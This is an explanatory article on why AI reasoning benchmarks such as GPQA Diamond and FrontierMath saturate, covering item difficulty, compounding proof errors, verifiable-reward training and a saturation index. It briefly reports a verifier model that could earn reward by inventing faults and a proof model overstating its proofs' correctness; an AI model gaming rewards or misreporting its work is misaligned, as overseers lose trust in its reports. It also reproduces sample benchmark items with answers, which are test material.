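# Benchmark saturation and what proof and science-question benchmarks say about AI reasoning

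## What reasoning benchmarks test and what has happened to their scores

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. The answer key is a set of reference answers or a program that checks responses, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Items in reasoning benchmarks require several steps of inference rather than the recall of a fact. Many of these benchmarks are mathematical because, as Skuse points out in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, mathematics demands exact step-by-step work and a program can often check the result.

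Companies, universities and non-profit groups build benchmarks. OpenAI wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems that it developed with OpenAI funding. Developers publish scores for their own models when they release them, and outside evaluators, including Epoch AI, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, rerun the tests. The results can differ a good deal. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a science test, while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt, which the publishers of scores often leave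 out.

### Four formats for an answer

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade. One GPQA question, reproduced in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The solver must pick the energy difference at which the two could be clearly told apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and for the shorter of these lifetimes the uncertainty is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the first option is large enough. The grading program checks only the letter of the chosen option, not the rest of the response. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

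A final-answer question has no options to choose from, but the grade still depends only on a short result. Skuse gives this one from MATH: find all values of p such that, for every q > 0,

3(pq² + p²q + 3q² + 3pq) / (p + q) > 2p²q.

The left side simplifies to 3q(p + 3). Dividing both sides by q leaves 2p² − 3p − 9 < 0, which holds for p between −1.5 and 3. Negative values of p fail because q = −p would make the original denominator zero, so the answer is [0, 3). A solver who overlooked the denominator and just assumed that p could not be negative would get the same mark. FrontierMath uses a more flexible version of this format, in which the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression.

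Proof-style questions are graded on the whole written argument, and a correct conclusion with a faulty argument earns little or nothing. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten such questions from their own research. The sixth is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Each vertex is assigned a number, and for each edge the difference between the numbers at its two ends is squared. A set S of vertices is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers, the squares for edges inside S add up to at most ε times the total for the whole graph. The question is whether some constant c > 0 exists such that every graph, for every ε between 0 and 1, has an ε-light set containing at least a fraction cε of its vertices. A random guess at yes or no would be right half the time, so someone has to read the argument to assess the solution.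 For a later round of the project, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 expert referees, who rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit to reject. The top two ratings counted as a pass.

A formal proof is a proof in a programming language such as Lean, which a computer checks step by step. A very small one reads:

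`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here is a reference to a theorem already in Lean's library. Lean would reject the line if that theorem proved anything else. The proof therefore needs no referee, but someone must still check that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attaches this condition to any result of this kind.

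### The benchmarks that recur

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. Most published scores are for its Diamond subset, which has 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right. Humanity's Last Exam is broader, with 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* says the exam is intended to be "the final closed-ended academic evaluation".

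FrontierMath consists of final-answer questions that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. All but twelve sample questions are private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Tiers 1–3 contain 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains 43 research-level problems.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students from more than 100 countries, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. The USA Mathematical Olympiad is a similar national contest. Both require full written proofs, and researchers have used their problems, and sometimes their official judges, to test AI.

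First Proof is a series of ten-problem batches from working mathematicians, who had solved each problem but not yet published the solution. The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment without official grading. Expert referees graded the second in June and the third in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil did best of the five systems on the third batch, with nine problems right, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven.

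Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests models on 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems. For each one, a model gets one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove it in Lean.

### The usual recipe, and GPQA as an example of it

For years most reasoning benchmarks shared four features, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes. The tasks were text only, the output was easy to grade, human experts could do the tasks within several hours, and those experts did them better than the models. Such benchmarks are convenient because every model can take the same text as input, a program can grade thousands of responses in minutes, and the question writers can also supply the answer key. Epoch AI now considers this design obsolete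 and proposes giving up at least one of the four features.

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, is the standard example of benchmark saturation. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, scores 31% on the Diamond questions in Vals AI's runs, not far above guessing. Vals AI also tested later models under one protocol, so their scores are easier to compare than the scores developers report.

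| Model | Announced | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

The rise from 50% to 95% took 21 months, and half of it came in the four months between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports somewhat higher figures for the same jump, from 50.6% to 77.3% with one attempt per question. It also reports that scores rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, and only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology.

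With that announcement, a model also passed human experts on the test for the first time, though the margin depends on which experts are meant. The most often quoted scores, 65% for people with or pursuing a PhD in the field and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, come from the larger GPQA set from which Diamond was drawn. Diamond's questions were picked partly because the original validators had answered them correctly, so those validators' scores on it would be nearly perfect and it needed a separate baseline. OpenAI therefore recruited new experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. The comparison is fair within limits, and OpenAI itself added that passing this baseline did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect.

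Top scores barely rose after February 2026. By October, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded was 96.3%, less than a point above the score Vals AI recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the comparison that accompanies OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions. Epoch AI called the test "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

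### Saturation, stagnation and the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it meets two conditions. The best models must score close to the benchmark's ceiling, and they must be statistically indistinguishable, meaning that the gaps between their scores are no larger than chance would produce on a test of that size. This is narrower than common usage, in which "saturated" often means that scores are high or that models have caught up with humans. GPQA Diamond now meets both conditions. It did not in September 2024, when o1 passed the experts, because scores on it later rose by more than 20 points.

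The ceiling is the score a perfect solver would get. It is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. If a 200-question test has ten wrong answers in its key, a solver who gets everything right will score 95%. Finding the exact ceiling requires rechecking every item, and Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in.

A benchmark is stagnant when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but well below the ceiling. A single set of results can meet this definition, as in the first run of FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none, a difference too small to separate them statistically. Stagnation can come from a weakness that all current models share, or from a noisy or faulty test, and it can end when a new kind of model arrives.

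By a graded index of how tightly the top five scores cluster, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. The index does not by itself check for the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant instead. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a cruder rule, counting a benchmark as surpassed once any model reached 80%. Of the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, 27 had passed that mark, and of the 25 that had not, 60% dated from 2025. The 80% rule would have retired GPQA Diamond in the spring of 2025, when it still had most of a year of use left in it. They also noticed that developers tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it, which means that the flat end of a curve is often missing from company announcements. (GPQA is a partial exception, since OpenAI still reported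 it for GPT-6 Astra.)

Scores on other benchmarks have changed differently from GPQA's. On MATH, leading models scored about 5% at its release in 2021, and o1 scored 94.8% in 2024. When FrontierMath came out in late 2024, models solved less than 2% of it, by Epoch AI's count. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on Tier 4. Later that year Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and GPT-6 Astra then reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026, so the earliest and latest scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections don't account for such a large rise. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam can still rise considerably. With tools such as web search, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, the reverse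 of their order on GPQA and FrontierMath.

Scores have risen at different speeds on different benchmarks, and the differences need explaining. On one test, scores climbed steadily to near the maximum over two years. On another, they stayed near zero and then approached the maximum within months, while on a third they are still about a third short of it. Models that got nearly every final answer right have also at times scored close to zero when graders read their arguments, and it is not obvious what such a low score shows about their reasoning. Part of any trend comes from the benchmark itself, including the difficulty of its items, the answer format and the scoring rule, so anyone interpreting a trend needs to know how large that part is.

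## Why scores on some benchmarks rise slowly and others quickly

Scores on two benchmarks can follow very different curves even when models improve at a steady rate, because a score depends on the test as well as the model. The test's spread of question difficulty, scoring rule and choice of questions all affect the curve. Models also improve faster at some kinds of task than at others. Developers can train them more easily on tasks that a program can check, and models handle text better than images.

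### Easy, hard and mixed items

An item response model gives the chance that a solver answers an item correctly. In its common logistic form the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the solver's ability and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The number a, the item's discrimination, sets how steeply the chance climbs as ability passes difficulty. The expected score on a whole benchmark is the average of P over its items.

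Suppose that a = 2 for every item and that a new generation of models raises ability from 3 to 5. On a test whose items all have difficulty 4, the expected score rises from about 12% to 88%. On a test whose difficulties range evenly from 0 to 8, it rises from about 38% to 62%. The models improved by the same amount in both cases, but many items on the mixed test were already easy for the old models or are still too hard for the new ones, so scores on those items barely change. The table extends the example and adds a test whose items all have difficulty 8.

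| Ability | All items at 4 | Items from 0 to 8 | All items at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | <1% | 13% | <1% |
| 3 | 12% | 38% | <1% |
| 5 | 88% | 62% | <1% |
| 7 | >99% | 87% | 12% |
| 9 | >99% | 99% | 88% |

Ability rises by two units from each row to the next. On the hardest test, scores stay below 1% for three rows and then reach 88% within two more. Someone looking only at that test's scores could mistake the rise for a sudden leap in ability.

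GPQA's long climb looks like the middle column, and the jump on FrontierMath Tier 4 during 2026 looks like the last one. The resemblance is weak evidence of steady growth in ability, since a real burst of ability would also make scores jump. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the same kind of curve to whole-benchmark scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with a slope for each benchmark that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. On the resulting combined index, the ability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. They also warn that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all their scores come from the flat start of the curve. A score near zero gives very little information about how much better a model would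 have to be to do well.

Multiple-choice tests hide the flat start because guessing earns points. The item response model in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) therefore has a guessing floor of 1/k for an item with k options. In the standard form of such a model, the chance of a correct answer is 1/k + (1 − 1/k)P, where P is the chance of answering correctly without guessing. GPQA has four options, so GPT-3.5's score of 31% corresponds to an average P of 8%. GPQA too might have started with very low scores if its questions had come without options.

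Real benchmarks differ in how widely the difficulty of their items is spread. In *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), the fitted difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 0.29 on HellaSwag, where the solver picks the most likely continuation of a text. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has a clear gradient from easy items to hard ones. The 820-item test in *GIM* (2026) is at the difficult end, with many items above the ability of any current model. The strongest model gets full marks on about 39% of the items. Scores on a test like this should rise gradually, because each improvement brings only some of the remaining items within reach.

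A benchmark's questions can also leave gaps in difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated question difficulties for 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. For most benchmarks, they ran 12 models of very different sizes, with up to 32 tries per question. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. On the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, the five largest gaps between questions adjacent in difficulty cover half the range. On GPQA Diamond, the five largest cover about a quarter. A model can get better at problems whose difficulty falls inside a gap without any change in its score, even over repeated runs.

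Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recalls that some supposedly hard mathematics tests were saturated when o1 came out, while GPQA lasted about two years. The figures from Sun and colleagues cannot establish whether GPQA lasted longer because its questions vary more in difficulty. They show that AIME's questions cover its difficulty range less evenly than GPQA Diamond's do, but every test is rescaled to the same 0-to-1 range, so the widths of those ranges cannot be compared.

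### One wrong step can spoil the whole solution

If a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole proof is correct with probability p²⁰.

| Chance that a step is sound | Chance that all 20 are sound |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70 points to the score under all-or-nothing grading, but would add only nine if graders gave credit for each step. The all-or-nothing score rises fastest late, when scores on a test of single steps would already be near the maximum. Scores on final-answer questions follow much the same pattern if the questions take many steps, although a solver whose errors happen to cancel can still get the mark.

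*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length of task a model can finish. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, that is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. A short-task benchmark on which scores rose from 99% to 99.9% would therefore look stagnant, even though the length of tasks the model could finish had grown tenfold.

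The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever came before it, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions hold using a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models got the first turn almost perfectly right, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this further drop from inserted errors.

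*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared accuracy on the same first steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task. In all four experiments, run on two open reasoning models, accuracy was lower in the longer version. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. This suggests that a 40-step problem can be harder than two 20-step problems in a row, and that p²⁰ is too generous a guide to longer work.

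Success rates alone cannot show how reliability changes within a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord presented this as suggestive and, according to Zhao, concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same curve as a declining failure rate. Suppose the chance of success at each step is 0.99 in half of all tasks and 0.90 in the other half. The average success rate is then 47% for 20 steps and 34% for 40, well above the 22% that squaring predicts, even though the failure rate within each task never changes.

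Repairing errors makes the biggest difference. If a model gets 90% of steps right at first, then finds and fixes nine in ten of its errors, 99% of its steps are sound and its chance of getting the 20-step proof right rises from 12% to 82%, even though its first attempts are no better. A model that cannot recognise its own errors gets none of this benefit. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a proof-writing model tended to declare its proofs correct when a separate checking model easily found flaws. After they trained it to assess its own work, up to eight rounds of writing and revision substantially raised its scores on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, according to their automatic grader. Scores on a proof benchmark can therefore rise quickly because models have learned to check their work, even if their first drafts have improved only a little.

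### Questions chosen because models fail them

Many authors try their draft questions on current models and discard the ones the models get right, so the finished test starts near zero whatever subject it covers. For example, Deveci and Ataman describe ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, as designed to be impossible for the models of the day. A low starting score on such a test shows that the filter worked. Measuring how models do on the subject in general would require their score on the questions before filtering.

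Filtering also produces some early progress for free. Imagine 1,000 draft questions, of which a model can never solve 500 and solves each of the others half the time. The authors run it once and keep the 750 or so questions that it fails. Its score on the new test is zero by definition. If someone runs the same model again, it will solve about 125 of the 750, or 17%, with no improvement at all. Newer models that differ from the old one in their particular weaknesses get a similar bonus. (Filtering also concentrates questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers one of those correctly appears to fail.)

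GPQA Diamond selects questions that are hard for people, which does not force models' scores to start at zero. FrontierMath Erdős excluded any problem that a person or an AI system had solved by August 2026, however hard it had been, so the near-zero scores in the first run apply only to problems that were still unsolved.

Test builders may also select in the opposite direction, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero for years attracts few users. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, raises the possibility that test builders favour domains where they expect progress within months of publication. METR notes that this would bias a collection of benchmarks towards fast-moving subjects. Scores on a typical benchmark would then approach the maximum sooner than scores on a test made of typical tasks.

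### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards when a program supplies the score, such as by comparing a final answer with the answer key or running a piece of code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this method applies only where something can check the output objectively. It therefore suits mathematics and coding far better than essay writing.

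Rare success is the main difficulty, and it is another reason scores stay low and then rise quickly. In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same question many times, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. With 64 attempts, a model that solves a question one time in a thousand has a 6% chance of at least one success. If it solves the question one time in twenty, the chance is 96%, and training can then make those occasional successes regular.

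The contest results of 2024–25 fit this account well. According to Shao and colleagues, rewarding correct final answers took models from poor scores to saturation on AIME and similar contests within a year. The same models still often produced invalid proofs, because the reward did not depend on the argument. *ProofVerifier* (2026) gives the same reason for the slower progress on proofs, noting that a final answer is easy to check, while a reward for proofs has to assess every part of the reasoning. On GPQA, o1's much larger gain in physics than in biology also supports this account, though less clearly. Physics questions more often come down to the kind of calculation that developers can generate and check in bulk, but biology questions may also depend more on facts that reasoning cannot supply.

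Checkable tasks also have an advantage after training. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and can compare its version's output with the original's any number of times. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, says that the precise specification lets models keep track of their progress over very long runs. Models have rebuilt one program whose reference version has about 16,000 lines of code, a task that Adamczewski guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

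There is also evidence that uncheckable tasks can become checkable. Shao and colleagues had experts grade sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a model, the verifier, to predict the grades. They trained a second model to check that the faults the verifier listed were real, since the verifier could otherwise get full reward by inventing faults. They then used the verifier's grades to reward a proof-writing model, which also got some reward for assessing its own proofs accurately. With a large amount of computation, the resulting model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Expert graders confirmed the results. Scores on proofs had lagged behind scores on final answers because there was no cheap and reliable way to grade proofs,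 and they caught up quickly once there was.

A broader comparison gives the training explanation less support. Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open-ended ones, and found no meaningful difference in how saturated they were. This is evidence against the idea that benchmarks saturate sooner when their format is easy to grade. It is an imperfect test of the training explanation, however, because many open-ended tasks are also easy to check. Programs written by a model, for example, are open-ended answers that a computer can check by running them.

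### Pictures and space

Models do worse on many visual and spatial tasks than on text tasks that people find about as hard. Staff at Epoch AI laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the assembly manual, and asked at which step each part is first used. The best models got about 40% right in the spring of 2026, when GPQA was already saturated. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a person can do the task in well under half an hour. Burnham thinks visual reasoning is improving rapidly from a lower starting point.

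For each of several domains, METR estimated the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. As of mid-2025, this length was 50 to 200 minutes or more for mathematics contests, science questions and software, and it was doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its graphical interface, it was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. In terms of the item response formula, models' ability at computer use was lower but rising as fast, so scores on a computer-use test would stay near the bottom for longer and could then rise just as quickly.

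Poor vision is probably only part of the reason some scores rise slowly. OSWorld, a computer-use test based on screen images, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models were also far behind people on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying code instead of looking at the page, so acting over many steps may be as much of a problem as seeing. Selection also contributes, since some visual puzzles were chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI.

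Progress also differs between domains for reasons unrelated to the tests. METR estimated the doubling time for Tesla's self-driving system at about 20 months, based on its performance on the road rather than on a benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the pattern across domains as "jagged", with similar exponential trends in many domains but very different levels.

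### Comparing the explanations with 52 benchmarks

The survey by Deveci and Ataman is a useful check because it covers every kind of test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reporting, including ones they later dropped. It dates from late 2025 and uses scores gathered up to August 2025. The following counts combine the release years in its list with its totals.

| Release year | Benchmarks | Some model had reached 80% | No model had |
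|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Age separates the solved tests from the unsolved ones better than any other factor in the survey. Deveci and Ataman overstate this when they say that models had surpassed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025, since 10 of those 34 were still unsolved. But the trend is steep, much steeper than in the data of Akhtar and colleagues, where the share of saturated tests rises only from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five. The two studies measured different things, since Akhtar and colleagues' index can also be high on a new test that no model can do yet.

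Several of the explanations above would produce the same table without age itself being a cause. More generations of models have surpassed an older test's difficulty level. Its authors wrote it for weaker models and, if they filtered the questions, filtered them against those models. Its questions have also had longer to leak into training data. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but there were only four private tests.

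Training on checkable rewards explains the differences between subjects less well. Deveci and Ataman found that most of the solved benchmarks were in mathematics, general knowledge, reading and common sense, while programming and tool use remained difficult. Programs can check code as easily as they can check a number, so if checkability were enough, the coding tests should have been solved along with the mathematics ones. Age again explains part of the difference, since six of the seven programming tests in the survey date from 2024 or 2025. Many of them also set longer tasks, such as changing several files of a real project so that everything still works, and one mistake can fail the whole task. Nor does this kind of training explain the initial rise in scores on most of the commonsense and reading tests, which are old enough that scores were already high before developers began using it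 at scale.

Both of the older tests that no model had passed, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, ask about videos. That fits the lag in visual tasks, but two tests are too few to establish it, and companies may have stopped reporting scores on them. The survey has no data on the difficulty of individual items, so it cannot show whether tests whose items vary widely in difficulty take longer to saturate.

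Models have since beaten some of its unsolved tests, including FrontierMath. On GraphWalks, where a model has to follow links through a very large network, Claude Mythos reached 80% in 2026, up from earlier scores that Epoch AI puts at under 40%. A jump that large is expected when each step becomes slightly more reliable, because the gains multiply over a long chain of steps. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly and are still well below 80%.

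## Testing whether a benchmark still separates the best models

When five models score within a few points of one another, their order may be due to chance, because each answered a limited number of questions and a different set of equally hard ones would have produced slightly different scores. Akhtar and colleagues built an index that compares the gap between the best models' scores with the variation expected from chance. Calculating it requires only the top five scores on a leaderboard and the number of questions.

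### Calculating the saturation index

The standard error of a score is roughly how much it would change with a different sample of questions. For a model that gets a share s of n questions right, it is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller effective size, n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 by default. With that default, a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. They do this because a few benchmarks in their sample have hundreds of thousands of questions. With the full n, the standard errors would be so small that even trivial gaps between scores would look meaningful.

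If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, the calculation has three steps:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap divided by SE. The saturation index, S, falls from close to 1 to close to 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when S is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9 and very high from 0.9 upwards. The formula suits scores that average over a fixed set of questions. Other measures, such as pass@k (the share of items solved at least once in k attempts), need their own error estimates.

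S measures only how tightly the scores cluster, so a high value can also mean that progress has stalled. Treating the best score so far as the ceiling doesn't help, because the best model always reaches it. On LiveBench, a regularly updated set of mixed tasks, the top five models scored only about 79%, but their scores were within 1.09 points of one another and S was 0.99.

### A worked example with FrontierMath

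According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, ten of the 295 problems are public, which leaves 285 for scoring. Each is worth one point or nothing. If the top five models solved 267, 267, 260, 254 and 250 of them, they would score 93.7%, 93.7%, 91.2%, 89.1% and 87.7%. The range of these hypothetical scores is realistic, since Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in Epoch AI's own run, as The Decoder reported.

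With the default α, the effective size is √285, or about 16.9. The standard error of the gap is √((0.0592 + 0.1077)/16.9) = 0.099. The gap is 0.060, so R is 0.60 and S is 0.70 (0.698 before rounding, just short of "high"). If the fifth model had solved one more problem, S would be 0.72, which counts as "high". If Claude Fable 5 were in fifth place with its 87%, S would be 0.65.

The choice of α matters far more than a problem or two.

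| α | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.9 points | 0.15 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 9.9 points | 0.60 | 0.70 | Moderate, almost high |
| 1 | 285 | 2.4 points | 2.46 | 0.002 | Very low |

At α = 0, the size of the test has no effect, and at α = 1, the formula gives the ordinary standard error. The default is a compromise between the two, and no measurement of how much scores vary supports it.

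Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter across their 60 benchmarks. They measured how strongly the benchmark rankings under other settings correlated with the default ranking, and what share of benchmarks kept the same label.

| Change from the default | Rank correlation | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

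The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, but only 11 of the 60 kept their labels at α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues say that most changes were to a neighbouring label, but under their formula many must be larger. Moving from the default to α = 1 multiplies R² by √n, which raises S to the power √n. On any test with more than about 170 questions, a "moderate" benchmark becomes "very low", and a "high" one drops at least two levels.

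### Choosing the right error for a comparison

The ordinary standard error (α = 1) doesn't work with these labels. Suppose five models have exactly the same ability and their mistakes are independent. Luck alone would typically put the first and fifth about 1.6 standard errors apart, so S would be about 0.08 at α = 1, which counts as low saturation even though the test doesn't separate the models. MATH-500, a 500-question selection from MATH, is close to this case. Its top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%, and S is 0.92 by default but only 0.14 at α = 1. With the default setting, S for five equal models would typically be a sensible 0.86 on a 285-question test, but only about 0.63, or "moderate", on a 30-question contest.

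The default causes a different problem when combined with a conventional significance test. Akhtar and colleagues state that models are statistically alike if R is at most 1.96, the usual 95% threshold. That corresponds to an S of about 0.02 or more, which includes nearly all of the "low" range. Humanity's Last Exam has an R of 1.23, below the threshold, yet they describe it as having strong discriminative power. They also say that the 6.7-point gap on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, exceeds its uncertainty, but they list an error of 8.6 points. With the ordinary standard error, R is about 8.7 for Humanity's Last Exam and 4.2 for TruthfulQA, so both benchmarks clearly separate their first and fifth models. Both conclusions are therefore right, but the enlarged error from the default setting doesn't support them.

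S is more useful for ranking many benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster than for deciding whether one model beats another. To compare two particular models, it is better to use their answers to each question. Both took the same test, so only the questions that one solved and the other failed contribute to the difference in their scores. In the FrontierMath example, the first model fails 18 problems and the fifth fails 35. Suppose they have 12 of these failures in common. The first model then fails 6 problems that the fifth solves, and the fifth fails 23 that the first solves. The standard error of the difference is √(6 + 23), or about 5.4 problems, so the gap of 17 problems is 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.5.

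The threshold should also be stricter when someone compares the first and fifth models because they are furthest apart. Among five equally good models, the highest and lowest scores would differ by more than about 2.7 standard errors in 5% of cases. The gap in the example passes this stricter test only when the standard error is calculated question by question. The leaders are 7 problems ahead of the third model, which is only about 1.1 ordinary standard errors. A leaderboard can therefore separate first place from fifth without showing which of the top three is best.

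### Which kinds of benchmark saturate

To find out what makes benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, up-to-date leaderboards and regular use, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded the properties of the final 60. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

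They tested six expectations about which benchmarks saturate faster. "Templated" tests repeat a fixed pattern of words, such as "What is the capital of...?"

| Expected to saturate faster | Number compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests than private ones | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests than multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | More saturated, but also older (48.9 against 32.9 months on average) |
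| Synthetic or partly synthetic tests than human-written ones | Not stated | Expert-written tests less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age; fully synthetic tests also low, but recent |
| Closed-answer tests than open-ended ones | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests than newer, less-used ones | All 60 | A slight rise with age, not statistically significant; no significant link with citations once age was accounted for |
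| Templated tests than varied ones | 14 and 46 | No statistically significant difference |

The result on private tests has attracted attention because hiding the questions is a standard precaution. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues list the benefit of hiding them among the myths they reject. Four private tests are far too few to support that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true share among private tests would run from about 7% to 93%, so a large protective effect would be easy to miss.

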